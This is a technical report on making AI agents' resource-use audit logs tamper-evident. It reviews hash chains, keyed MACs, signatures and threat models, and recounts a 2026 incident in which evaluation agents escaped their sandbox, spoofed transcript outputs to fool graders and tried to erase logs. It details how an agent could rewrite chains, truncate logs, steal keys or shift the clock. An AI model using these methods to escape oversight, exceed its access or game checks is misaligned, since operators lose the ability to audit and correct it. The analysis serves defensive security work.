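# Tamper-evident audit logs for AI agents that can write to their own environment

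## What must the log record, and what does the agent's write access put at risk?

An audit log is a running record of what a computer system did that lets someone later reconstruct events and work out who was responsible. An AI agent, like older software, may be able to change the log of its own actions. A log is tamper-evident if a later check reveals any such change. The focus here is the record of how much computing time, model text, storage, network traffic and money an agent used, and the techniques that keep the agent from erasing or forging that record unnoticed.

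### Agent, harness, host and log

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model its task and a list of available tools, then reads each reply. When a reply requests a tool, for example to run a command, write a file or start a job, the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model for the next round. Here, "agent" means the model together with the permissions it holds. The host is the machine, virtual machine or container in which the agent acts, and the operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it uses.

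Tool requests pass through the harness, which makes it the natural place to write the log. In most of the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the log is a plain-text JSON file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they compared agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism. A coding agent writes its own audit log to files that its tools can modify, whereas an operating system keeps an audit trail that the audited program cannot change. By default, the model's output also runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent. Li and colleagues judged 65 of 116 textbook operating-system mechanisms to be missing from agents, including resource quotas and tamper-proof audit. Without a quota to stop an agent at its limit, an overrun may appear only in the log, which the agent's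 tools can modify.

### What an entry about resource use holds

Each log entry must show who used a resource, when, which resource, how much, and under what authorisation. From here on, this report uses an invented example. An operator authorises an agent to use 100 GPU-hours in one week (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The agent uses up this allowance on job A, which takes 40 GPU-hours, and job B, which takes 60. It then runs job C, which nobody approved and which takes another 30. Total use is 130 GPU-hours, and the log holds one entry for each job.

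| Entry | Who | When | Resource | Amount | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent, job A | Monday | GPU time | 40 GPU-hours | weekly allowance |
| 2 | agent, job B | Wednesday | GPU time | 60 GPU-hours | weekly allowance |
| 3 | agent, job C | Sunday | GPU time | 30 GPU-hours | none |

Published lists of what agents should log cover actions and approvals better than amounts. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) specifies eight fields for each event: the action the model proposed, the policy check, the human approval, what actually ran, what changed, and the origins of the content, the code and the delegated authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. Neither list has a separate field for quantity,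 so the 30 in job C's entry would have to be recorded under "effects" or "outputs". A log could satisfy both lists and still leave the operator unable to add up GPU-hours. The log also needs to specify the unit, because agents consume different kinds of resources that can't be added together. Li and colleagues point out that tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter a model, are both a computing resource and money.

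An account name alone may not show who acted, because an agent can start sub-agents, and in the experiments of Li and colleagues these inherited their parent's permissions. Practice seems weakest on the authorisation field. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 industry survey, with the caveat "if representative", in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Without that field, the operator can still see that the three entries total 130 hours against a limit of 100, but cannot tell from them which 30 hours nobody approved.

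### What the agent can reach

The log file is only the most obvious target. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute, counts log settings and audit reports as audit information alongside the records, and requires protection for the logging tools as well. For an agent with write access, six things deserve a separate look:

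- the log file, where the agent could change job C's entry directly;
- the logging program, which the agent could alter so that it skips job C;
- the program's settings, for instance a threshold below which it ignores small jobs;
- the secret keys that the program uses to authenticate entries;
- the clock, from which entries take their times;
- the program that verifies the log, which the agent could replace with one that always reports success.

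An agent that can set the system clock can falsify dates in the log without editing the file. NIST tells organisations to take time stamps for audit records from internal system clocks. If the agent sets that clock one day ahead before job C starts on Sunday, an unaltered logging program records the correct amount but dates the job to Monday, so the 30 GPU-hours count towards next week's allowance. The agent may not need control of the system clock if the harness takes the time from elsewhere. All three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) accepted a time that a tool returned.

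Three degrees of access describe how much of this lies within an agent's reach.

With *file access*, the agent can change only the files that its own user account may write. If the harness runs under the same account, these may include its program files, its settings and any key stored with them. Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents by sending them messages as an outside party with no direct access to the host. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Tampering with the log succeeded on three of the four agents, changing the configuration on two, and overwriting the agent's own code on one. On NemoClaw, which runs an agent inside a locked-down container, the attackers could not change the code or configuration but could still tamper with the log, so protecting the program does not by itself protect what it writes. Because the attackers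 could act only through the agent, the results in effect measure the agents' own file access. They don't measure how often an agent would use that access unprompted.

Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents, reasoning that their environments and privileges are more tightly controlled. In experiments by Li and colleagues, however, a write that the file tool refused succeeded through the command shell, which makes that reasoning look doubtful for agents on a developer's own machine. An operator who wants to know what an agent can write should therefore check the permissions of the whole process rather than the rules of one tool.

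With *administrator access*, the agent controls the whole host, including its logging programs, settings, keys and clock. It also controls any verification program that runs on the same host.

With *account access*, the agent holds credentials for the cloud account or log service outside the host. This access neither requires administrator access nor follows from it, because an agent confined to ordinary files may find a cloud key in one of them, while an agent with full control of its host may hold no outside credentials. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents that manage clusters of machines, lists the audit trail and any cloud credentials within reach of the agent or its tools among the assets at risk.

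The agent's access can also change while it works. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that leading coding agents now generate parts of their own harness code and configuration. It describes a hypothetical sequence in which an agent loosens a test, gives a new tool write access and finally disables the approval step that governed that tool. No single step has to look alarming. An assessment made on Monday may be out of date by Sunday, when job C runs.

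### How a record can go wrong

Six things can happen to the log in the example.

| Operation | Meaning | In the example | Total in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | someone changes an existing entry | job B's 60 becomes 30 | 100 |
| Deletion | an entry disappears from among the others | job B's entry goes | 70 |
| Truncation | entries disappear from the end | job C's entry goes | 100 |
| Reordering | entries change places | job C moves ahead of job B | 130, but B now seems to break the limit |
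| Forged insertion | an entry appears for something that never happened | a false approval for 30 extra hours | 130, apparently all approved |
| Event never written | something happens and no entry records it | job C runs unlogged | 100 |

Truncation is listed separately because, unlike deleting the middle entry, it leaves no gap in the numbering. Deleting the last entry leaves a well-formed log of two jobs that together use exactly the allowance. The same two entries would remain if job C had never been logged, so in a plain file the operator cannot tell whether someone deleted its record or the record never existed.

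Papers differ on which kinds of tampering they consider, and a claim of "100% detection" covers only the kinds on its list. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider four: editing, deletion (including truncation), reordering, and forking, where the holder of a log shows different histories to different readers. Their list omits forged insertion. They also deliberately exclude events that never reach the log, stating that their recorder guarantees the integrity of the events it receives but not that it receives every event. Ensuring that every event is recorded, known as completeness, requires different methods from protecting integrity.

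### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A tamper-proof log is one that nobody could alter. A tamper-evident log may be alterable, but checking it reveals the change. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, ask how agents can log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", which combines prevention and detection. NIST's catalogue treats these as separate requirements. Organisations are to protect audit information from unauthorised change, and to alert someone when they detect one. Under the Singapore document, deployers likewise have two duties, to make logs tamper-evident and to protect them.

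Storage that prevents changes is tamper-proof only against parties who cannot bypass it, so calling it tamper-proof is meaningless without naming those parties. Tamper evidence requires someone to run the check with a verification program that the agent has not replaced. The check may also show only that an entry changed, so an operator could learn that someone altered job B's entry without learning that the figure used to be 60.

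### Hash, message authentication code and signature

Nearly all tamper-evident logs rest on three cryptographic tools.

A *cryptographic hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, changing one character gives an entirely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The output therefore works as a fingerprint of the input. Anyone who has kept the fingerprint h = H(m) of an entry m can later test whether the entry has changed. But computing a fingerprint requires no secret, so an agent that changes job B's entry from 60 to 30 can compute the new fingerprint as easily as the logging program computed the old one. If h is stored beside the entry in the same file, the agent can replace both.

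A *message authentication code*, or MAC, is a keyed fingerprint t = MAC(k, m), computed from a log entry m and a secret key k. Without k, the agent cannot produce a valid t for an entry it has altered. Checking t requires the same k, so anyone who can verify the log can also forge it.

A *digital signature* uses two keys. The logging program signs a message m with a private key, s = Sign(sk, m), and anyone can check the result with the matching public key, Verify(pk, m, s). NIST gives signed hashes as an example of how to protect audit records because the organisation can hand out the public key while keeping the private key confidential. Surapani and colleagues note that a signature proves that the holder of a key produced it, but not that a human understood or intended the action. A program that signs "job C, 3 GPU-hours" also produces a valid signature even if the figure is false.

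If a log uses a MAC or a signature, detecting tampering depends on protecting the secret key. An agent that can read the key can forge entries, even if it can't change the key. File access as defined above covers only writing, so anyone making a claim about a keyed scheme also needs to state which files the agent's account can read.

### Why the threat assumption must name what the agent can write

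A claim that a log is tamper-evident is incomplete unless it specifies what the agent can access. If only the administrator can read the file that holds a MAC key, the MAC exposes edits by an agent with ordinary file access. With the same logging code, an agent with administrator access can read the key and compute valid MACs for altered entries, so the MAC no longer exposes its edits.

Podala Narasimha gives a complete threat model, which assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent's choice of tools and arguments. The trusted components include the cluster's control software, the kernel of each machine and the gateway through which tool calls pass. The model, the agent process, whatever the agent reads and any code it generates are untrusted. Because the kernel is trusted, the guarantees do not hold for an agent with administrator access to one of those machines.

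Bindschaedler and colleagues state theirs in terms of time. If an adversary takes over the host at time t<sub>c</sub>, entries from before t<sub>c</sub> can be protected against later change, but nobody can vouch for the truth of entries from after it. That fits an intruder who arrives on a particular day better than an agent that had administrator access from the start. The operator may be unable to tell when, if ever, such an agent began to interfere, and so which entries came before t<sub>c</sub>.

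None of this requires a malicious agent. Podala Narasimha lists "benign failure" as a threat, meaning harm from model error or a feedback loop with no adversary present, and mentions runaway loops that exhaust a budget. Surapani and colleagues also assume that models are unreliable rather than malicious. An agent told to free disk space might delete old logs as clutter. In a prompt injection attack, the model might follow instructions in a web page or support ticket as if they came from its user. If an agent's score depends on keeping costs low, lowering the recorded cost may be the easiest way to improve the score. These examples don't establish that agents have erased such records.

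The cause of tampering affects how hard it is to detect. A clean-up script that cuts a log in half will not recompute any fingerprints, so even a simple check against a fingerprint stored elsewhere will expose the damage. Someone who plants instructions for the agent may know exactly how the log works. Pirch and colleagues assume that their attacker has the source code and knows the default location of the log files. A scheme that has to withstand that attacker cannot depend on the agent behaving well or not knowing how the log works.

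## Have agents erased or obscured records of what they did?

AI agents falsified parts of their own logs in at least one well-documented incident, in July 2026, although every false entry investigators found looked like a small test. OpenAI was running two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified vulnerability. The agents got out of their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts of the incident. A team of three outsiders, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also published an account after working at OpenAI's offices for six days.

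### Why the agents tampered

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. Many had tasks that nobody could complete through the permitted vulnerability. They soon found a forbidden way to produce the correct answer. In their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated grader would read the transcript, see how they got the answer and fail them, but OpenAI was not running any such check.

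In at least 20% of the transcripts, the agent's reasoning showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcript. Earlier counts, which used looser criteria, were near 50%. When the agent gave a motive in its reasoning, it was always to fool the automated grader, not a human reader.

The same motive could apply to a resource log if an agent's score depended on low costs. But the records at issue in July covered commands, outputs and messages, not GPU-hours or money.

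### What they could write, and what survived

Five sets of records matter for reconstructing the incident, and the agents' access differed from one to the next.

| Record | Where it was | What the agents could do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log files inside an agent's container | the agent's own environment | edit and delete them | some agents tried to delete theirs |
| Transcripts | OpenAI | falsify tool results before they entered the transcript | at least 96 contain false entries, and most lack some activity |
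| Message board | a software package server at OpenAI | post messages; by 19 July, control the machines underneath | OpenAI copied it on 20 July |
| Agents' logs on an outside machine | a cloud customer's sandbox that the agents had taken over | anything, as administrators | Hugging Face retrieved some |
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | unclear, though they had administrator access to parts of its systems | Hugging Face matched them with the agents' logs |

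The false entries in the transcripts are the clearest evidence of tampering. Some agents gained control of software outside their containers and could then make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". In the GPU example, the equivalent would be an entry for a harmless file listing at the moment job C started.

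These entries were already false when they entered the log, so a scheme that only detects later changes would have found nothing wrong with them. However, the agents' preparation for this method remained visible in the transcript, and the method could not remove anything already recorded there.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes how two agents independently obtained administrator access to the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July. OpenAI had not given them this access. The evaluations had resumed on 7 July after an earlier security problem, so two days later an assessment of the logs based on the permissions OpenAI granted would have been wrong.

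Several agents also looked for ways to erase what their transcripts already contained. They could delete the log files in their own containers, and some tried, but others reasoned that a grader would use a different copy. Wijk and colleagues think those agents were right. They found no transcript that an agent had edited, though they could not rule it out.

OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but says that no attempt it observed affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see". That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts that contain false tool calls, especially since Wijk and colleagues believed that a grader would have used transcripts like the ones they received. Perhaps the graders and monitors read a separate record, or perhaps OpenAI counts a log as unaffected if it correctly stores whatever output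 came back, forged or not. The outside team did not resolve the discrepancy, because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims.

### How much of the record investigators recovered

Most of the transcripts are missing a small part of what their agent did. To estimate how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They could not have made this estimate from the transcripts alone, because a transcript with a gap doesn't reliably show how much is missing.

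Ordinary failures seem to account for at least part of the gap. When a container resets, the latest stretch of the transcript disappears, and an unknown share of the transcripts break off early. But some agents tried to cause resets to lose the incriminating part. The investigators saw no attempt succeed by 13 July and were fairly confident that none had, but they acknowledged that they might have missed a success because the reset would have wiped the evidence. An accident and a deliberate deletion can leave identical logs, as with job C's missing entry.

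OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had obtained administrator permissions on the machines that ran it, so agents may have been able to alter messages before the copy was made. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages, and considered it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the copy, but they had no transcripts from 19 July with which to check. An earlier copy, stored elsewhere, would have reduced this uncertainty.

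Hugging Face first described its log of the attack as full, and later as partial. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an analysis of "the full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. A fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, followed on 27 July. In that account's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says it retrieved "some of the agent logs" and was "able to recover" about 17,600 actions. These are only the actions that survived, and their share of the total cannot be determined from this figure.

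Those logs came from the outside machine on which the agents had administrator access, so the agents could have changed or deleted them. The logs are more credible because Hugging Face could match them with its own platform logs, which recorded some of the same actions from the receiving end. The agents had also encrypted some of the material they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of it. Hugging Face also said in its first disclosure that it had to separate genuine impact from decoy activity.

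On 16 July, Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had driven the attack. The answer came four days later from records that OpenAI and Hugging Face held separately. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its systems, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

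The surviving records were also hard to review. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days and had to delegate most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and the team could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

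### The 55 websites

Evidence from a second set of events is much more limited. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), who work for the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours investigating what OpenAI agents had done on government and other websites, using only public data. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the agents accessed data from 55 sites between March and 20 September 2026, and that most of this data was public. The agents appear to have been researching health and other statistics, possibly as part of an evaluation.

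When the agents had trouble reaching the information, they turned to public web services. The records in question are mostly traces of this activity on those services, not log files on the agents' own machines. Majid and colleagues found that some of the agents' tactics "left records erased or inaccessible". An inaccessible record may still exist in a private account, and the company that runs the service could perhaps retrieve it, while an erased record may be gone for good. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which relays *Financial Times* reporting, describes temporary mailboxes and private accounts, as well as access logs that the agents deleted or made inaccessible.

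Because of the missing records, Majid and colleagues could not rule out, from public information alone, that the agents had accessed sensitive data. Agents retrieved data from test versions of several websites, but as far as the investigators know, all of it was public. For a climate data site, they found attempts to reach files that could have exposed non-public information, but no evidence that the attempts had worked.

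The firm also could not establish whether the agents meant to hide anything. "It's possible that the agents were deliberately using these tools to cover their tracks", its co-founder Pippa Thompson said, according to Yeni Şafak. The alternative was that the records were lost as a side effect of a test's constraints, which is plausible because a temporary mailbox expires whether or not its user has something to hide. Some press coverage is more definite. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) presents the erasure as a way to obscure hacking attempts and attributes the phrase "deliberate subterfuge" to the firm's report. Since the firm could not establish intent, deliberate concealment is only a suspicion here.

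A wiki administrator, not an agent, deleted at least one of the missing records. It was a request for help that an agent working on the Australian health statistics had posted on the public wiki on 21 June. Majid and colleagues could still read it because someone had preserved a copy elsewhere. They also used web archives and public reports from a website-scanning service.

OpenAI has the main access to the agents' reasoning logs, and the affected websites hold some records of their own, as Zainab Ali Majid pointed out in remarks relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*. OpenAI described most of the activity as "routine research tasks", and the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that the agents had accessed no private information, according to Yeni Şafak. Outsiders have no complete public record to check either statement against.

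### Losing the copies by accident

In April 2026 an agent accidentally deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS, along with its backups, because they were stored on the same volume.

The same thing could happen to an audit log. Suppose the operator in the GPU example copies the log every night to a second folder on the same volume. The copy would help if the agent damaged one file, but not if it deleted the volume. A backup protects the log only if the permissions that let the agent delete the original don't also let it delete the copy.

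### How often does this happen?

The 7% figure from July is not a rate for agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues worked with transcripts it had selected because the agents had used the message board or shown signs of the intrusion. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, because the evaluation was meant to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

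The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to cheat, so they had less cheating to hide.

OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym evaluations. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions, which suggests that the July conditions were unusually bad. But the result comes from the model's developer, and it concerns break-ins rather than log tampering. An agent with permission to write to its log can change it without breaking into anything.

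One of OpenAI's examples from training is closer to everyday work. An agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular date and hour. The interface offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator access and changed it, and the training process rewarded the result. The agent falsified a time stamp, though not to conceal anything, since the task had asked for that time. The same kind of change would move job C into the following week.

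These cases show that agents have occasionally falsified or destroyed records. They can't be used to estimate how often an agent doing an ordinary task under normal safeguards would tamper with the record of what it used.

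## What does a hash chain prove about a log the agent can edit?

A hash chain links the entries of a log so that changing one entry changes the hash of every later one. It needs no special hardware or outside service, and most tamper-evident logs build on it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping, which predates AI agents. How much a chain proves depends on what the person checking it already knows, because an agent that can rewrite the whole file can also rebuild the chain.

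### How the links work

Each entry m<sub>i</sub> gets a fingerprint

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, i, m<sub>i</sub>)

where H is a cryptographic hash function, i is the entry's number and h<sub>i−1</sub> is the fingerprint of the entry before it. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed public value h<sub>0</sub>, for instance a string of zeros. The latest fingerprint is the head. To verify the log, a program starts from h<sub>0</sub>, recomputes every fingerprint from the entries and compares each result with the stored one.

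The head commits to everything before it. If two different logs had the same head, working backwards from the end would reveal two different inputs with the same hash, and finding such a pair is infeasible with SHA-256. A verifier who knows the correct head can therefore be confident that a log matching it is the original, entry for entry. But if the verifier takes the head from the same file as the entries, the check shows only that the file is consistent with itself.

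The chain needs a fixed starting value to protect the oldest entries. If any value could serve as the start, an agent could delete job A's entry and present the rest as a complete chain that begins from job A's fingerprint. It would also go unnoticed if a clean-up script discarded the oldest entries.

The links alone fix the order of the entries, but sequence numbers help show what went wrong. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead and adds each decision to a hash chain. Its verification program reports the first break it finds and identifies it as a gap in the numbering, a wrong predecessor, or an entry that no longer matches its own fingerprint. Since the number is part of the input to H, an agent that deletes an entry can't simply renumber the rest. The last number gives the length of the log, so the head fixes both the length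 and the content.

The program must also turn different entries into different bytes. If it joined the fields of job C's entry without a separator, "C" and "30" would become "C30", and so would a job named "C3" that used 0 GPU-hours. The agent could then swap one entry for the other without changing the fingerprint. The same entry must always produce the same bytes, which JSON, the text format of most agent logs, doesn't ensure because it allows fields in any order and extra spaces between them. Two programs could write the same unaltered entry differently, compute different fingerprints and raise a false alarm.

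The usual remedy is RFC 8785, which sets rules for sorting fields, writing numbers and removing unnecessary spaces. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format for agents, requires it. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and has no official standing so far.

Even when two programs agree on the bytes, they may interpret them differently. In *PCM*, a protocol for messages between agents, Ghosh (2026) gives the example of 1e400, which one JSON reader treats as infinity and another as an error. If job C's entry contained the amount twice, once as 30 and once as 3, two programs could confirm the same fingerprint and then add up different totals. Ghosh's protocol rejects both kinds of input before it checks anything else.

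### Changing job C's entry

Here is the log of the three jobs with invented four-character fingerprints. Real SHA-256 fingerprints have 64 characters when written out in hexadecimal.

| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| start | fixed value | 0000 |
| 1 | job A, 40 GPU-hours | 7c1e |
| 2 | job B, 60 GPU-hours | b490 |
| 3 | job C, 30 GPU-hours | 2fa8 |

Suppose the agent changes job C's entry from 30 GPU-hours to 3 and changes nothing else. The verifier computes 7c1e for entry 1 and b490 for entry 2, and both match the hashes in the file. For entry 3 it computes H(b490, 3, "job C, 3 GPU-hours") and gets e63d, but the file contains 2fa8, so verification fails at entry 3.

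Some formats don't protect the newest record. In Sharif's format, each record holds the fingerprint of the previous record but not its own, so no fingerprint covers the newest record until the next one is added. If job C's record is the last in the file, the agent can change 30 to 3 and every link will still match. An optional signature on each record would reveal the change if the agent did not hold the signing key.

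### Rebuilding the chain

After changing job C's amount, the agent only has to replace 2fa8 with e63d for the log to pass. Changing an earlier entry takes slightly more work. If the agent cuts job B's amount from 60 to 30, it must recompute two fingerprints.

| Entry | Content after the change | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | job A, 40 GPU-hours | 7c1e |
| 2 | job B, **30** GPU-hours | **51d7** |
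| 3 | job C, 30 GPU-hours | **98c4** |

The total is now 100 GPU-hours, exactly the allowance, and the whole chain verifies. An agent that can run a short script can do a full rewrite like this. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, uses a similar numbered chain and acknowledges that chaining alone does not stop an attacker from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new chain.

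This limit is well known, but the usual terms can make it sound more remote than it is. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a system that screens genome-editing plans drawn up by AI agents, states that the system's hash chain detects accidental corruption and unprivileged tampering "but not a privileged rewrite". Privileged here means having administrative control of the log and its verifier, and the paper's threat model assumes that the adversary cannot write to the audit store at all. When the log is an ordinary file under the agent's own account, the only privilege the agent needs is permission to write to that file.

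Dos Santos (2026) makes a similar distinction in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, which concerns agents that try to break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. A "local" adversary can edit files but cannot forge outside signatures, and a "full-rewrite" adversary can recompute the chain. But anyone who can edit the whole file can also recompute a plain chain, so the two adversaries differ only in whether they choose to do it, which is a weak basis for trusting a log.

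If the operator has kept the original head, 2fa8, somewhere the agent cannot reach, comparing it with the rewritten head, 98c4, reveals the change. Ali and colleagues provide a way to publish the head outside the system but do not operate an external store. Dos Santos and Kodathala also recommend storing the head with an outside party, or anchoring it.

In aiAuthZ, the log's location protects it more than the hash function does. The gateway, its policies and its log run on machines for which the agent holds no credentials, so even an agent with administrator rights on its own host cannot edit an entry. Kodathala says that a fully compromised gateway host defeats the design, and that a rewrite of the whole audit database could be detected only by comparing it with an externally stored chain head. Kodathala's tests of the chain cover edits and deletions. The log records only the calls that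 pass through the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools of two agent systems switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

### Cutting off the end

Deleting job C's entry is even easier than changing it, because the agent has nothing to recompute. Entries 1 and 2 remain, with b490 as the head. The log is now identical to the one that existed on Wednesday after job B, so every fingerprint matches. As Ali and colleagues explain, every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so without further information a verifier cannot distinguish a truncated log from one that never had more entries.

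The verifier has to know how far the log should extend, so BioFirewall's verification accepts a head and an entry count that someone has kept separately. The count identifies which entry to check after the log has grown. An operator who kept "2fa8, 3 entries" can compare 2fa8 with the fingerprint of the third entry in a log that now has fifty. If they match, the first three entries are unchanged. If the agent has cut the log back to two entries, there is no third entry to compare. A count without a head would expose the missing entry but not a rewrite that left the number of entries the same. Neither helps with entries written after the operator last recorded the head and count.

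In Sharif's format, each session should end with a closing record, inside the log itself, that gives the number of records. A session without one counts as "orphaned". Crashes also leave orphaned sessions, and the draft recommends that monitoring systems add the missing closing record and attribute the ending to a crash. If an agent cut off job C's entry, the monitoring system could therefore record the deletion as a crash. An agent that writes its own unsigned log can also add a new closing record with a lower count.

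### Deletions that the format permits

A log may contain personal data that the operator must erase by law. If every lawful erasure broke the chain, people would soon ignore the alarms. The two available solutions differ in how much undetected tampering they allow by an agent that can write to the file.

In Sharif's format, a "tombstone" replaces the erased record. Its content differs from the original, so its fingerprint doesn't match the one stored in the next record. The tombstone therefore carries a copy of the original fingerprint, and the verifier accepts the mismatch. The agent could exploit this by replacing job B's record with a tombstone, copying the fingerprint b490 into it and giving a legal reason for the deletion. The log would then pass with 60 GPU-hours missing, unless the verifier also requires proof that someone authorised the erasure.

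Kodathala avoids this problem by computing each row's fingerprint from a digest of the content instead of the content itself. The gateway can later erase the encrypted content and leave the row, its digest and its fingerprint in place. It appends a record of the erasure to the chain. For a resource log, the operator could keep the amounts in the part that never needs erasing.

### Adding a secret key

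A keyed chain replaces the public hash function with a message authentication code:

t<sub>i</sub> = MAC(k, t<sub>i−1</sub>, i, m<sub>i</sub>)

To cut job B's amount to 30, the agent would now have to compute new tags for entries 2 and 3, which it cannot do without the key k. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), on keeping safety records intact while an agent runs in a loop, proves a version of this claim for a numbered chain with unambiguous encoding. In the proof, a valid tag on the first entry that differs from the original log would be a forged MAC, and forging one is infeasible without the key. BioFirewall offers an optional keyed chain, which also detects changes by an adversary who can write to the store but does not hold the key.

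A key does not prevent truncation. If the agent removes job C's entry, the tags on jobs A and B are still genuine. *Safety Does Not Compose* addresses this with checkpoints, which are authenticated records of the chain's latest tag and length. The agent's system makes a checkpoint in every iteration of its loop, so only entries added since the last one can be removed undetected. But the verifier must have the latest checkpoint, because an agent that can restore an old copy of the log and the checkpoint from the same moment leaves two files that agree with each other.

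A shared key also doesn't identify who wrote an entry. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) shows, in an experiment with agents that pass authority to one another, that a valid tag proves some holder of the shared key produced it, but not that the authorisation still matches what its originator granted. If the harness and several sub-agents share k, any of them could have produced a valid approval for job C. Kodathala notes a related limit in the MACs that aiAuthZ uses to identify people. The gateway also holds the users' keys, so the tags can satisfy the operator but not an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator.

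Digital signatures avoid that problem because outsiders need only the public key to verify them. The program can sign each entry, including its link to the previous one, or sign only the head at regular intervals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that truncation remains possible, since a signature authenticates only the entries supplied.

Who holds the signing key also matters. In Sharif's format, the agent signs records with its private key. This lets the operator detect changes made by whoever stores the log, but an agent that can read its key can alter job C's record and sign it again. The draft acknowledges that evidence is weaker when an agent records its own actions. It allows self-recording at the two lowest of its five trust levels and recommends an independent recorder with a separate key at the others. In AGTP-LOG, another draft published through the IETF, the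 log's operator signs every statement, so the agent never controls the key.

### Stealing the key and asking for a signature

An agent can defeat a keyed log by reading the key, or by getting the program that holds the key to sign something false.

The agent may be able to read the key easily. The released version of BioFirewall, by Ali and colleagues, creates a key at installation and keeps it in the same process as the screening software. The key is used to sign the "passports" that accompany approved plans, and the researchers say a signature shows only that nobody without access to that process has altered the passport. For real use, they recommend keeping the key in a managed secret store or a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing its keys. They also recommend making signing a separate service and ensuring that the party that verifies signatures cannot create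 them. They have not built any of this. In an ordinary coding agent, the harness often runs under the same account as the agent's tools, so a key in a settings file would be no better protected than the log.

If the agent steals the key, it can rewrite the log offline, including entries from before the theft unless the key changes over time. Moving the key into a separate service prevents the theft, but the agent can still rewrite the whole log if the service signs whatever it receives. The agent could submit an altered entry for job B that lists 30 GPU-hours, receive a valid signature, and then submit job C's entry with a link to the altered one. The whole chain would still verify.

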